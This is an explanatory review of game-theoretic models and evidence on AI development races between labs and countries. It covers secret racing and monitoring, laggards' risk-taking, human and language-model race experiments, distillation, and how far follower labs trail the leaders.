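The threat to race works only if firms notice when a rival speeds up. Labs use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn about an advance months late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it. A firm that secretly races during this delay gains a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps it even if the rival then races too. If developing safely is half as fast as racing, a year of secret racing gives the firm a lead worth six months of full-speed work.

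The higher the hazard, the longer secret progress can go undetected before pacing breaks down. With the same numbers as before and a discount rate of 20%, pacing at a hazard of 6% a year holds only if secret progress comes to light within about eight months. At 10%, the limit is about four years, because the race that cheating would start is more dangerous. Below 5%, the firms prefer to race, however quickly cheating would be detected.

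A lab could therefore gain by proving to its rivals that it isn't secretly racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs let an independent evaluator of AI models, such as METR, follow their internal progress. The evaluator could report how capable a model is without revealing how the lab built it.

This version of the model probably understates the need for openness because it assumes a new AI model is harmless until the firm deploys it. The Hugging Face hack showed that a lab's internal work can endanger outsiders too.

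More openness isn't always better, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again, and neither firm is sure that its rival is rational enough ever to stop. If each trusts the other very little, they race until disaster strikes. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse. A firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped may wait for that news before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that still faster detection solves this, because a firm that stops can then count on a quick response. An annual report on each lab's progress might therefore achieve much less than continuous monitoring.

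### One careful lab or a rule for every lab

Fudenberg and Koh show when restraint is possible, but not how much it might reduce risk. Gan tries to estimate that reduction for three labs during a "takeoff", the period from when AI automates the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's model, a common rule makes all three labs spend the same share of their computing power on capability research, set at the level that maximises their combined payoff.

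Two forces make the labs go faster than this. A faster lab has a better chance of winning the commercial prize, and each lab counts only a third of the danger its research creates, because the other two labs bear the rest. The table shows the effect of removing each force in Gan's baseline scenario.

| | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
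| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest for the prize achieves 63 of those points by itself, or 91%. But if the labs first count all the danger they cause, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the contest and the labs' disregard for danger multiply each other's effects, since a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take a large risk for a small reward.

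These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. He then set the reward for speed to make the labs choose that share. The model doesn't predict how fast real labs will race, or prove that the contest is the main reason for the gap. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when removed first and 20% when removed second, an average of 44%.

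The benefit of a common rule also depends on safety research making progress during the extra time. If labs learned nothing from that research, delay would only prolong the danger, and labs would not slow down either when racing or under a common rule. It is also unclear whether anyone could hold labs to almost no research for nearly six years. A rule that delayed the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe. If the longer rule also required every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety, the chance would be 4.1%.

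If one lab alone cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, only 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. By Gan's formula, the chance would have fallen to about 61% even if the rivals hadn't reacted, so most of the benefit comes from the lab's own cut rather than its rivals' response.

A voluntary promise by all three labs to follow the common rule wouldn't last in this model either, because each would gain by speeding up again. Safety audits don't remove that incentive, and the White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects that the accord won't slow the race.

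Openness could remove the temptation without a rule. If every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would move all of them towards the danger together. Gan finds that the labs would then slow down to the pace of the common rule. Openness would require much more of labs than letting an evaluator measure their progress, because they would have to give their discoveries away. Real labs would probably publish late and keep their best ideas secret, which would partly restore the competition. Foreign competitors and people with harmful aims could also use the findings, and Gan's calculation includes neither.

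### Why the models disagree

The models reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about the danger, the prize and the players' ability to respond.

| | Danger if one player alone holds back | What the loser gets | Can the players respond to each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | Unchanged | Almost nothing | No |
| Abraham and colleagues | Unchanged if the rival accelerates | Less than the winner | Only in a repeated version |
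| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Lower only while that firm is ahead | Continuing but smaller profits | Yes, at any time |
| Gan | Lower by roughly that lab's share | A quarter of what the winner gets | No, each lab sets one research share |

Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, so delay never improves safety in this comparison. Suppose both players in Tan's example waited until the AI had a 90% chance of working. With even odds of being first, each would expect to lose $0.2 trillion, compared with $1.3 trillion if one of them deployed immediately. The cancellation effect leaves out this benefit of both players delaying.

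The harm also cancels out only partly when each competitor's careless work adds its own danger. Suppose each country that accelerates in the RAND example adds 20 to the expected harm, for a total of 40 if both do. A country whose rival accelerates then gets 38 by keeping to the normal pace and 30 by accelerating, so it should hold back whatever the rival does. Abraham and colleagues mention this kind of change to their model as a subject for future work.

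The harm cancels in Tan's model even if the second player gets a substantial share of the prize. But a higher payoff for second place still makes restraint easier. In the RAND example, raising that payoff from 40 to 70 halves the expected harm needed to make restraint stable, from 12 to 6. Tan assumes that the loser gets almost nothing because it is a country that would lose its independence. Some officials in Washington and Beijing may see the race this way, but the assumption poorly describes a lab that loses to another lab in the same country. Its staff would still have jobs, and its investors could own shares in the winner. Restraint between American labs should therefore be easier than restraint between the United States and China, unless a lab's leaders believe that whoever wins will rule everyone else.

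Finally, players need time to respond to each other, and they may have less of it as AGI gets closer. In the repeated version of the RAND model, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn money from ordinary AI until it does. Suppose c is only 5, so a country that accelerates alone gains 7 if AGI arrives that round, but loses 1 if it doesn't, because its rushed products fail. Mutual restraint is then stable only if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 12.5%. If rushed products are profitable, restraint depends on the threat of retaliation, which is weaker when AGI might arrive before anyone can retaliate.

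Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a research pause between countries. Such a pause can hold if neither country loses more from the monitoring needed to deter cheating than it gains from the agreement. But if computing power keeps growing during the pause, the later a country secretly resumes its research, the faster it will reach the frozen frontier and the less time inspectors will have to catch it.

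## Whether competitors who fall behind take more risks

A lab chooses how careful to be each time it builds a new model, and by then it usually knows roughly whether it is ahead or behind. In football, a team losing by one goal in the last minute often sends its goalkeeper forward for a corner kick, while the winning team keeps its goalkeeper in goal. The losing team accepts a higher chance of conceding again because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one.

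Economists have found the same logic in research races. Cabral's *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance* (2003) gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. In Cabral and Anderson's *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, players control how widely their relative position might swing, but not its average. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Rewards have a floor, so a player near it can't lose much more. Under some conditions, both players take risks while the race is close, and one soon gets well ahead.

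Suppose a lab is six months behind the leader and must choose between two research plans. The safe plan is certain to gain three months on the leader. The risky plan has a 20% chance of gaining nine months and otherwise gains nothing. The risky plan gains only 1.8 months on average, but it is the only one that could put the lab in front. A lab that cares only about coming first will choose the risky plan, while one that earns more the closer it gets to the leader may prefer the safe plan.

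Cabral (2000) shows in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* that a laggard may choose a different and less promising line of research, because following the leader's path gives it little chance of overtaking. The leader's advantage then tends to grow. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* also finds that followers are more likely to choose the riskier path, while leaders invest more. If a lab bets on an unusual design and it fails, its investors lose money, but the public is in danger only if the lab gambles by skipping precautions.

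### When a laggard cuts corners

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states to be the first to use a technology, such as an AI weapon, that would give the winner a lasting advantage. In each period, each state can deploy the technology or wait. Deploying a more powerful version makes a state more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. A state that waits may learn how to deploy the same version more safely, but its rival may win in the meantime.

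A simplified version with invented numbers shows which competitors take risks. A disaster is worth -100 to a competitor, losing is worth -50 and winning is worth 0. An immediate launch has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 20% chance of winning, or 2% if the competitor is very far behind. If the launch neither wins nor causes a disaster, the competitor's position doesn't change.

| Position | Chance of winning by waiting | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of launching now |
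|---|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 50% | 25 | 27.5 |
| Behind, but able to win by rushing | 0% | 50 | 45 |
| Very far behind | 0% | 50 | 54 |

Only the competitor in the middle row launches. If losing meant a loss of 20 instead of 50, it would wait too, because launching would then mean an average loss of 24. Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model, where the laggard cuts corners only if it badly wants to avoid losing and its older technology still has a reasonable chance of working.

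A laggard's launch is also more dangerous because the laggard understands the technology less well. In one of their examples, a laggard has an 11% chance of causing a disaster each time it uses its best version, while a state that has caught up can use an equally powerful version with a 1% chance. Helping a desperate laggard catch up can therefore make the race safer. But if the laggard had given up, catching up gives it a reason to start deploying, and the danger rises.

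The leader may also cut corners, to win before the laggard causes a disaster. If a disaster would harm only whoever caused it, the leader no longer has that motive, but the laggard is still tempted to cut corners.

Safety research can backfire in this model. In an example where losing matters less to the states, neither deploys anything while one is ahead if launching its most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. If safety research brings that risk just below 17%, both launch their most powerful versions immediately, and the overall danger is higher than before. Further safety improvements reduce the danger again.

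### When a close race is more dangerous

Trager also co-wrote a model with partly opposite results. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends *Racing to the Precipice* by letting luck affect who wins. When luck hardly matters and both sides know each other's capability, the laggard is always less careful than the leader, but both are least careful when the race is close. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader 0.25 points ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the laggard chooses 0.25. If the gap shrinks to 0.1 points, those levels fall to 0.2 and 0.1.

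The two models differ mainly in whether states can learn by waiting. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states learn as they wait, so two evenly matched competitors can both hope to win later with a safer technology. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose their safety level once, and more safety always means less speed. A lab that expects to learn a lot from another three months of testing is closer to the first case, while one that expects a rival to launch next week is closer to the second.

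When capabilities are secret, a competitor's risk-taking depends on whether it believes it is behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the race to build intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. By 1961, when it learned that the estimate was wrong, it had 40 of them and the Soviet Union had four. By contrast, most countries that are plainly far behind in nuclear weapons have not tried to catch up. These cases are weak evidence for the model, because the researchers chose them to illustrate it and because building more missiles isn't the same as building them carelessly.

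### People racing for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Their preregistered hypotheses were not supported. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task also did not predict their choices in the race. The findings about falling behind come from exploratory analyses they ran after seeing these results.

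Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid slightly more each round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they were level.

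Each Unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Someone who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group, and someone who chose it half the time faced half that risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

In a race of average length, two players who always choose Safe can each expect 59 units. Two who always choose Unsafe can each expect 61 units if the maximum risk is 10%, 27 if it is 60%, and 7 if it is 90%. Yet from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both other groups. The higher rate in the 10% group may not be due to the lower risk, because the researchers added that group later and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. The gap was not statistically significant in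 regressions that controlled for nationality and other differences.

Those regressions covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. In the fullest regression, the coefficient on the rival having just chosen Unsafe was 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who had just chosen Safe, this means 83% higher odds of choosing Unsafe next, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. In a different analysis that let the general level of recklessness vary between pairs, the coefficient fell to 0.282 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

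The evidence about position is weaker. In the fullest regression, the coefficient on being one step further ahead was −0.296 (p = 0.048), so players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. Without a control for the player's first choice, it was −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113). In simpler versions that assumed position had the same effect whatever the players had just done, the coefficient was positive, at 0.065 or 0.106, but not significant at the 5% level.

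The −0.296 coefficient applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. Adding the regression's other coefficients to it gives the estimated effect in each case.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −26% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −7% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +19% |
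| Both chose Unsafe | +23% |

After choosing Unsafe, players who are ahead tend to take more risks, which is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. The coefficient behind this reversal (0.466, p = 0.011) is better supported than the falling-behind effect. One possible reason is that players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include many people who would take risks anyway. The researchers warn against reading these associations as cause and effect.

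The game's rules create some of the pull towards Unsafe for a player who is behind. One Unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to beat a rival who always chooses Safe, and it carries a setback risk of only 10% even in the 90% group. A player who has made that move can expect about 99 units by choosing Safe from then on. The rival has to take a risk too or lose the prize, and if they lose anyway, their Unsafe choices do not reduce their payoff. A player could choose Unsafe on this reasoning alone, without any particular fear of falling behind.

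### Language models in the same race

The same two researchers joined a larger team that had AI language models play the game. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 340 of the human participants with seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model controlled both companies in 30 two-player races. Before each choice, it received a description of the race's current state and the risk, but it didn't see the rival company's choice until both had moved.

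Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Most models played much more uniformly than people. When the researchers sorted all the races into eleven common patterns of play, people's races fell into all eleven, but Claude Opus 5's fell into only two. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, while people's choices barely differed between the two.

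The models responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. But when the instructions described the company's executive as keen on risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position unless its instructions described the executive's attitude to risk. Across the models tested, changing that description from the most cautious to the most daring raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

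It is also unclear how well language models follow the game. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues don't report this check for the seven models they compared with people, which may have done much better. The results for those seven models are a poor guide to how a lab's managers would behave, since one sentence in the instructions can affect the models' choices more than anything that happens in the race.

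### From a game to a frontier lab

The finding most likely to apply to labs is that competitors become reckless when their rivals do. People also copy their partners in many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model rely on a similar threat of retaliation to keep each other pacing. Labs may find it harder to copy each other accurately, though, because players in the experiment saw every move their rival made, while a lab may have to guess how much testing a competitor skipped.

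Fernández Domingos and Han can't show that competition itself makes people take more risks, because every participant had a rival. A comparison with people developing the technology alone for the same prize would have tested this directly.

Their game also left out harm to others, which is central to the argument about AI. A reckless player could lose only their own earnings. People might be more careful if a mistake would harm strangers, or less careful because they would bear only part of the harm. Losing players faced no danger either, while a lab in second place can still cause a catastrophe. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, because each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own care. When neither side knows its capability and enmity is at its maximum, making both sides' precautions matter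 equally can halve the level of safety they choose.

Players risked only a few pounds in a task that lasted minutes, and they may have gambled partly to make it more interesting. A lab's leaders could lose their company or their lives, and they have months to think and staff to advise them. But a larger prize also makes falling behind more painful, so it isn't clear that higher stakes would make leaders more cautious.

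A lab's risk-taking also depends on who can influence its decisions. A board can refuse a launch, a regulator can delay it, and an investor who owns shares in two competing labs has little reason to want either to gamble on overtaking the other. Lenders may restrain a struggling lab, as they seem to have done with oil and gas companies. Investors who have backed only the lab that is behind may favor more risk, and a founder who controls most of the votes can overrule shareholders who want more caution. In Stafford and colleagues' terms, such a founder is most dangerous when the lab is too far behind to win by careful work but close enough that a rushed launch might succeed.

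## How a fast follower catches up

A lab that is behind can often catch up by copying instead of gambling. A fast follower is a lab slightly behind the leader that catches up cheaply by using what the leader has shown, released or leaked. The leader, or first mover, had to pay to find out what works. A distant laggard can read the same papers as a fast follower but lacks the chips and staff to act on them within months. A free rider also benefits from work it didn't pay for but may not want to compete. One example is a shop that runs its customer service on a free open-weight model.

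### Why copying is cheaper than discovering

Suppose the leader tries ten designs for a new model at $1 billion each, and only one works. A follower that knows which one worked can build it for $1 billion, or for $3 billion if it needs two more attempts to work out details the leader kept secret. Once one lab has made a breakthrough, the others also save money just by knowing that it can be done. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile.

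OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and several labs had their own versions within months. Epoch AI estimates that training one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. A speculative guess for o1 is ten times as many.

A follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. Followers also still do their own research instead of only copying. Epoch AI found that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs.

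The value of a cheap copy also depends on the job. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that imitators do best where they can notice mistakes and try again, as in programming. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and the leader's model gets each one right 99% of the time and the follower's 97%. The leader's model finishes the job without a mistake 82% of the time and the follower's only 54%. If both can retry each failed step once, those rates rise to 99.8% and 98.2%, and few customers would pay much extra for the difference.

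### Papers and job offers

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it published the weights and an account of its training methods. Any rival could use them, including the leading American labs, so published research helps the labs that are ahead as well as those that are behind.

A leader can protect its ideas by publishing less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". The public and rival labs must therefore take much of METR's conclusion on trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold back together only if they can detect each other's progress, so the secrecy that protects a lead can also make restraint harder. Giving an evaluator confidential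 access, as METR had, partly solves this problem.

Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs. In 2025 Meta, whose models had fallen behind, hired a group of well-known researchers from OpenAI and other labs for a new superintelligence team. The leader can respond by paying more or by telling fewer employees its secrets. It can't bar staff from joining a competitor, because California, where most of the American labs are based, doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. Pay probably helps American labs keep researchers from moving to Chinese ones. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, by Epoch AI's figures, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

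### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy part of its ability. Labs routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about followers who send a competitor's model millions of questions, against its terms of use, and train their own model on the answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). A single operation by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

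The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies, called distillation the core of those companies' model development, and said that Moonshot had used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They also listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out months after R1 and V3, so they could have contributed only to later updates.

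*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and points out that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI would both benefit commercially from a crackdown. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

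The best evidence on how much distillation helps a follower comes from open experiments. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models by training them on its outputs. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the largest of these models scored 62% and the smallest 34%, against 71.5% for R1. On a mathematics test the smallest scored 84%, against 97% for R1, so a follower that looks close on one test may be far behind on another. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a follower reach broadly similar ability with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

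The agencies advise labs to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. Altering answers could hurt honest customers whom a lab suspects by mistake. OpenAI also hides most of the reasoning its models write before they answer.

Distillation also makes a leader's own precautions less effective at protecting the public, if Anthropic is right that the copies are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument, but it is plausible, because a follower that wants a model's programming skill has no need to copy its refusals.

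### Stolen weights and rented chips

A follower that stole the leader's weights would immediately have the whole model. Most publicly known thefts have been of documents and code. In January 2026, for example, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the computing systems Google uses to train its AI. A lab can protect its weights by giving fewer people and machines access to them, but this slows its own researchers, so a lab in a close race may accept weaker security.

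Chips are easier to get legally, at least in the United States. Anthropic rents computing power from two competitors, Google and SpaceX. The leader can try to reserve the supply before others do, but that requires long commitments, which make insolvency more likely.

Chinese labs have a harder time catching up because the American government restricts exports of the best chips, although Epoch AI notes that these labs can rent chips through cloud companies or smuggle them in. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

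### Using the leader's model to build its successor

A follower can also use the leader's product in its own development work. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, MiniMax used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to write, analyse and improve its own software.

The economist Parker Whitfill uses this possibility to question the common view that recursive self-improvement would secure the leader's position. Suppose OpenAI's sixth model helps to build its seventh, and the seventh helps to build the eighth. A rival with access to the eighth can then use it to build a ninth, and might even finish it before OpenAI does. The rival hasn't paid to develop the seventh or the eighth, so if each cost OpenAI $20 billion, it has saved $40 billion, less what it pays in fees.

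Models already help build their successors. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) recounts that OpenAI said this of GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though more code doesn't mean equally faster progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. At the higher figure, a follower with full access to the leader's model would do a year's work in ten months. But in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had up to October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. If that help keeps growing, access to the best model will be worth much more to a follower.

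The effect on the lead depends on how many months the leader takes to turn one model into the next (T), how many months pass before rivals can use the new model (d), and how many months a rival then needs to build its successor (F). The rival finishes d + F − T months after the leader. The cases below are invented.

| | T | d | F | Rival's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader releases at once, rival equally fast | 4 | 0 | 4 | Level |
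| Leader keeps the model internal for two months | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 months behind |
| The same, with a slower rival | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 months behind |
| The same, but the leader adds five months of safety work | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 month ahead |

Access alone lets the rival draw level at best. To overtake the leader, it has to work fast enough to make up more than the release delay, or the leader has to slow down. A rival will often be slower, because it doesn't get the eighth model's weights, its training data or the methods behind it, and may have to reproduce much of that before it can build anything better. Whitfill's argument therefore better explains how followers keep up cheaply than how they pass a leader going at full speed.

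A leader can lengthen the delay by keeping its best model internal. If development speeds up until both companies need only one month per model, a two-month delay leaves the rival two models behind. But while it waits, the leader gives up sales that it needs to pay for its chips. Google DeepMind could afford this more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI. A close competitor may also force the leader to release its best model by releasing a strong one of its own, and then every other follower can use both.

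The leader can instead restrict access to the model. Running thousands of automated researchers takes a lot of computing power, so a cap on each customer's use could help, unless a follower spreads the work over thousands of accounts. Customers can also resent being shut out. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who accuses Anthropic of using its top model for frontier research while saying it will sabotage others who try. Howard argues that it would be safer for the leading lab to agree not to use its best model for frontier research, while letting everyone else do so. He thinks the frontier would then stop moving, but by Whitfill's reasoning it might not, because a rival with enough chips could use the leader's model to build a better one.

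A third defence is to sell a weaker version of the model, which slows the rival down. This succeeds only if customers will pay for a model too weak to help a competitor much. Such a model is hard to offer because programming is both one of the most profitable uses of AI and one of the most useful skills for building it. None of these defences works against someone who has stolen the weights.

### How many months behind the followers are

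The two leading American labs are so close that the order keeps changing. In April 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded, from both Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. This suggests the two labs are weeks rather than many months apart on that skill. The results don't measure the gap in general ability, or how the two labs compare with Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceX.

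*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread from 2024 onward, describes a longer cycle. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and OpenAI led for a while. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025 and then overtook OpenAI's. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer, suspects this was the same advance reaching Anthropic about a year later. If so, Anthropic was a fast follower that took the lead. METR's explanation, that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, could also be true, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

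For Chinese labs, the usual comparison is between the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, and the best closed models, most of which are American. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how such a scale can compare models that weren't tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* reports that from January 1 to May 28, 2026, the average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index, which Epoch AI describes as similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For each day in that period, Epoch AI looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day.

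This method slightly favors the follower, because it counts an open model as caught up even if the model is a little worse, as long as the difference is within the margin of error. Followers may also train for well-known tests, so *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are private, and found a larger gap on the private ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists more recent results for particular skills.

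| Measurement | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| General index, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2, released June 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

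AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like a Claude model from four months earlier on narrow tasks, and like one from seven months earlier on longer tasks.

The sources disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. AISI previously measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking, so it has narrowed there. But *How far behind are open models?* finds that the overall gap was smallest in January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

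Individual rankings can make the gap look smaller. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported in October that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three points behind the best American model on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot chose the 35 benchmarks it reported when it launched the earlier Kimi K3 in July. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Moonshot's own results showed K3 beating Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them.

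All these figures compare models that people outside the labs can test. If a leader uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and a follower releases its own at once, a measured gap of four months is an actual gap of seven. Followers may hold models back too, so outsiders can't correct the measured gap by adding a fixed number of months.

### If ideas spread more easily than chips

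Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that get more capability from the same number of calculations. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at something, each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. About 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that many in four months, and Epoch AI expects the leading labs' new data centres to contain millions of chips.

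Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The improvement came mainly from the later stage, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. That stage also uses computing power, so better methods may not explain all of the improvement.

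If methods leak, followers can match an existing model with less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a lab that learned every new method immediately could match today's best model in about seven months with a third of the computing power, or in about 15 months with a tenth. Export controls would then delay Chinese labs, but would not stop them from reaching any given level of ability.

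Even free access to every idea wouldn't make the labs equal. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many methods improve efficiency more at larger scales. In one hypothetical example, a method makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If a method like this leaked, the lab with the most chips would benefit most.

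Testing new ideas also takes computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. In this model, a follower with equally good researchers, human or AI, but a tenth of the leader's computing power would make discoveries only about 35% as fast. It could stay close by copying the leader but would struggle to overtake it. Kaplan, too, still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

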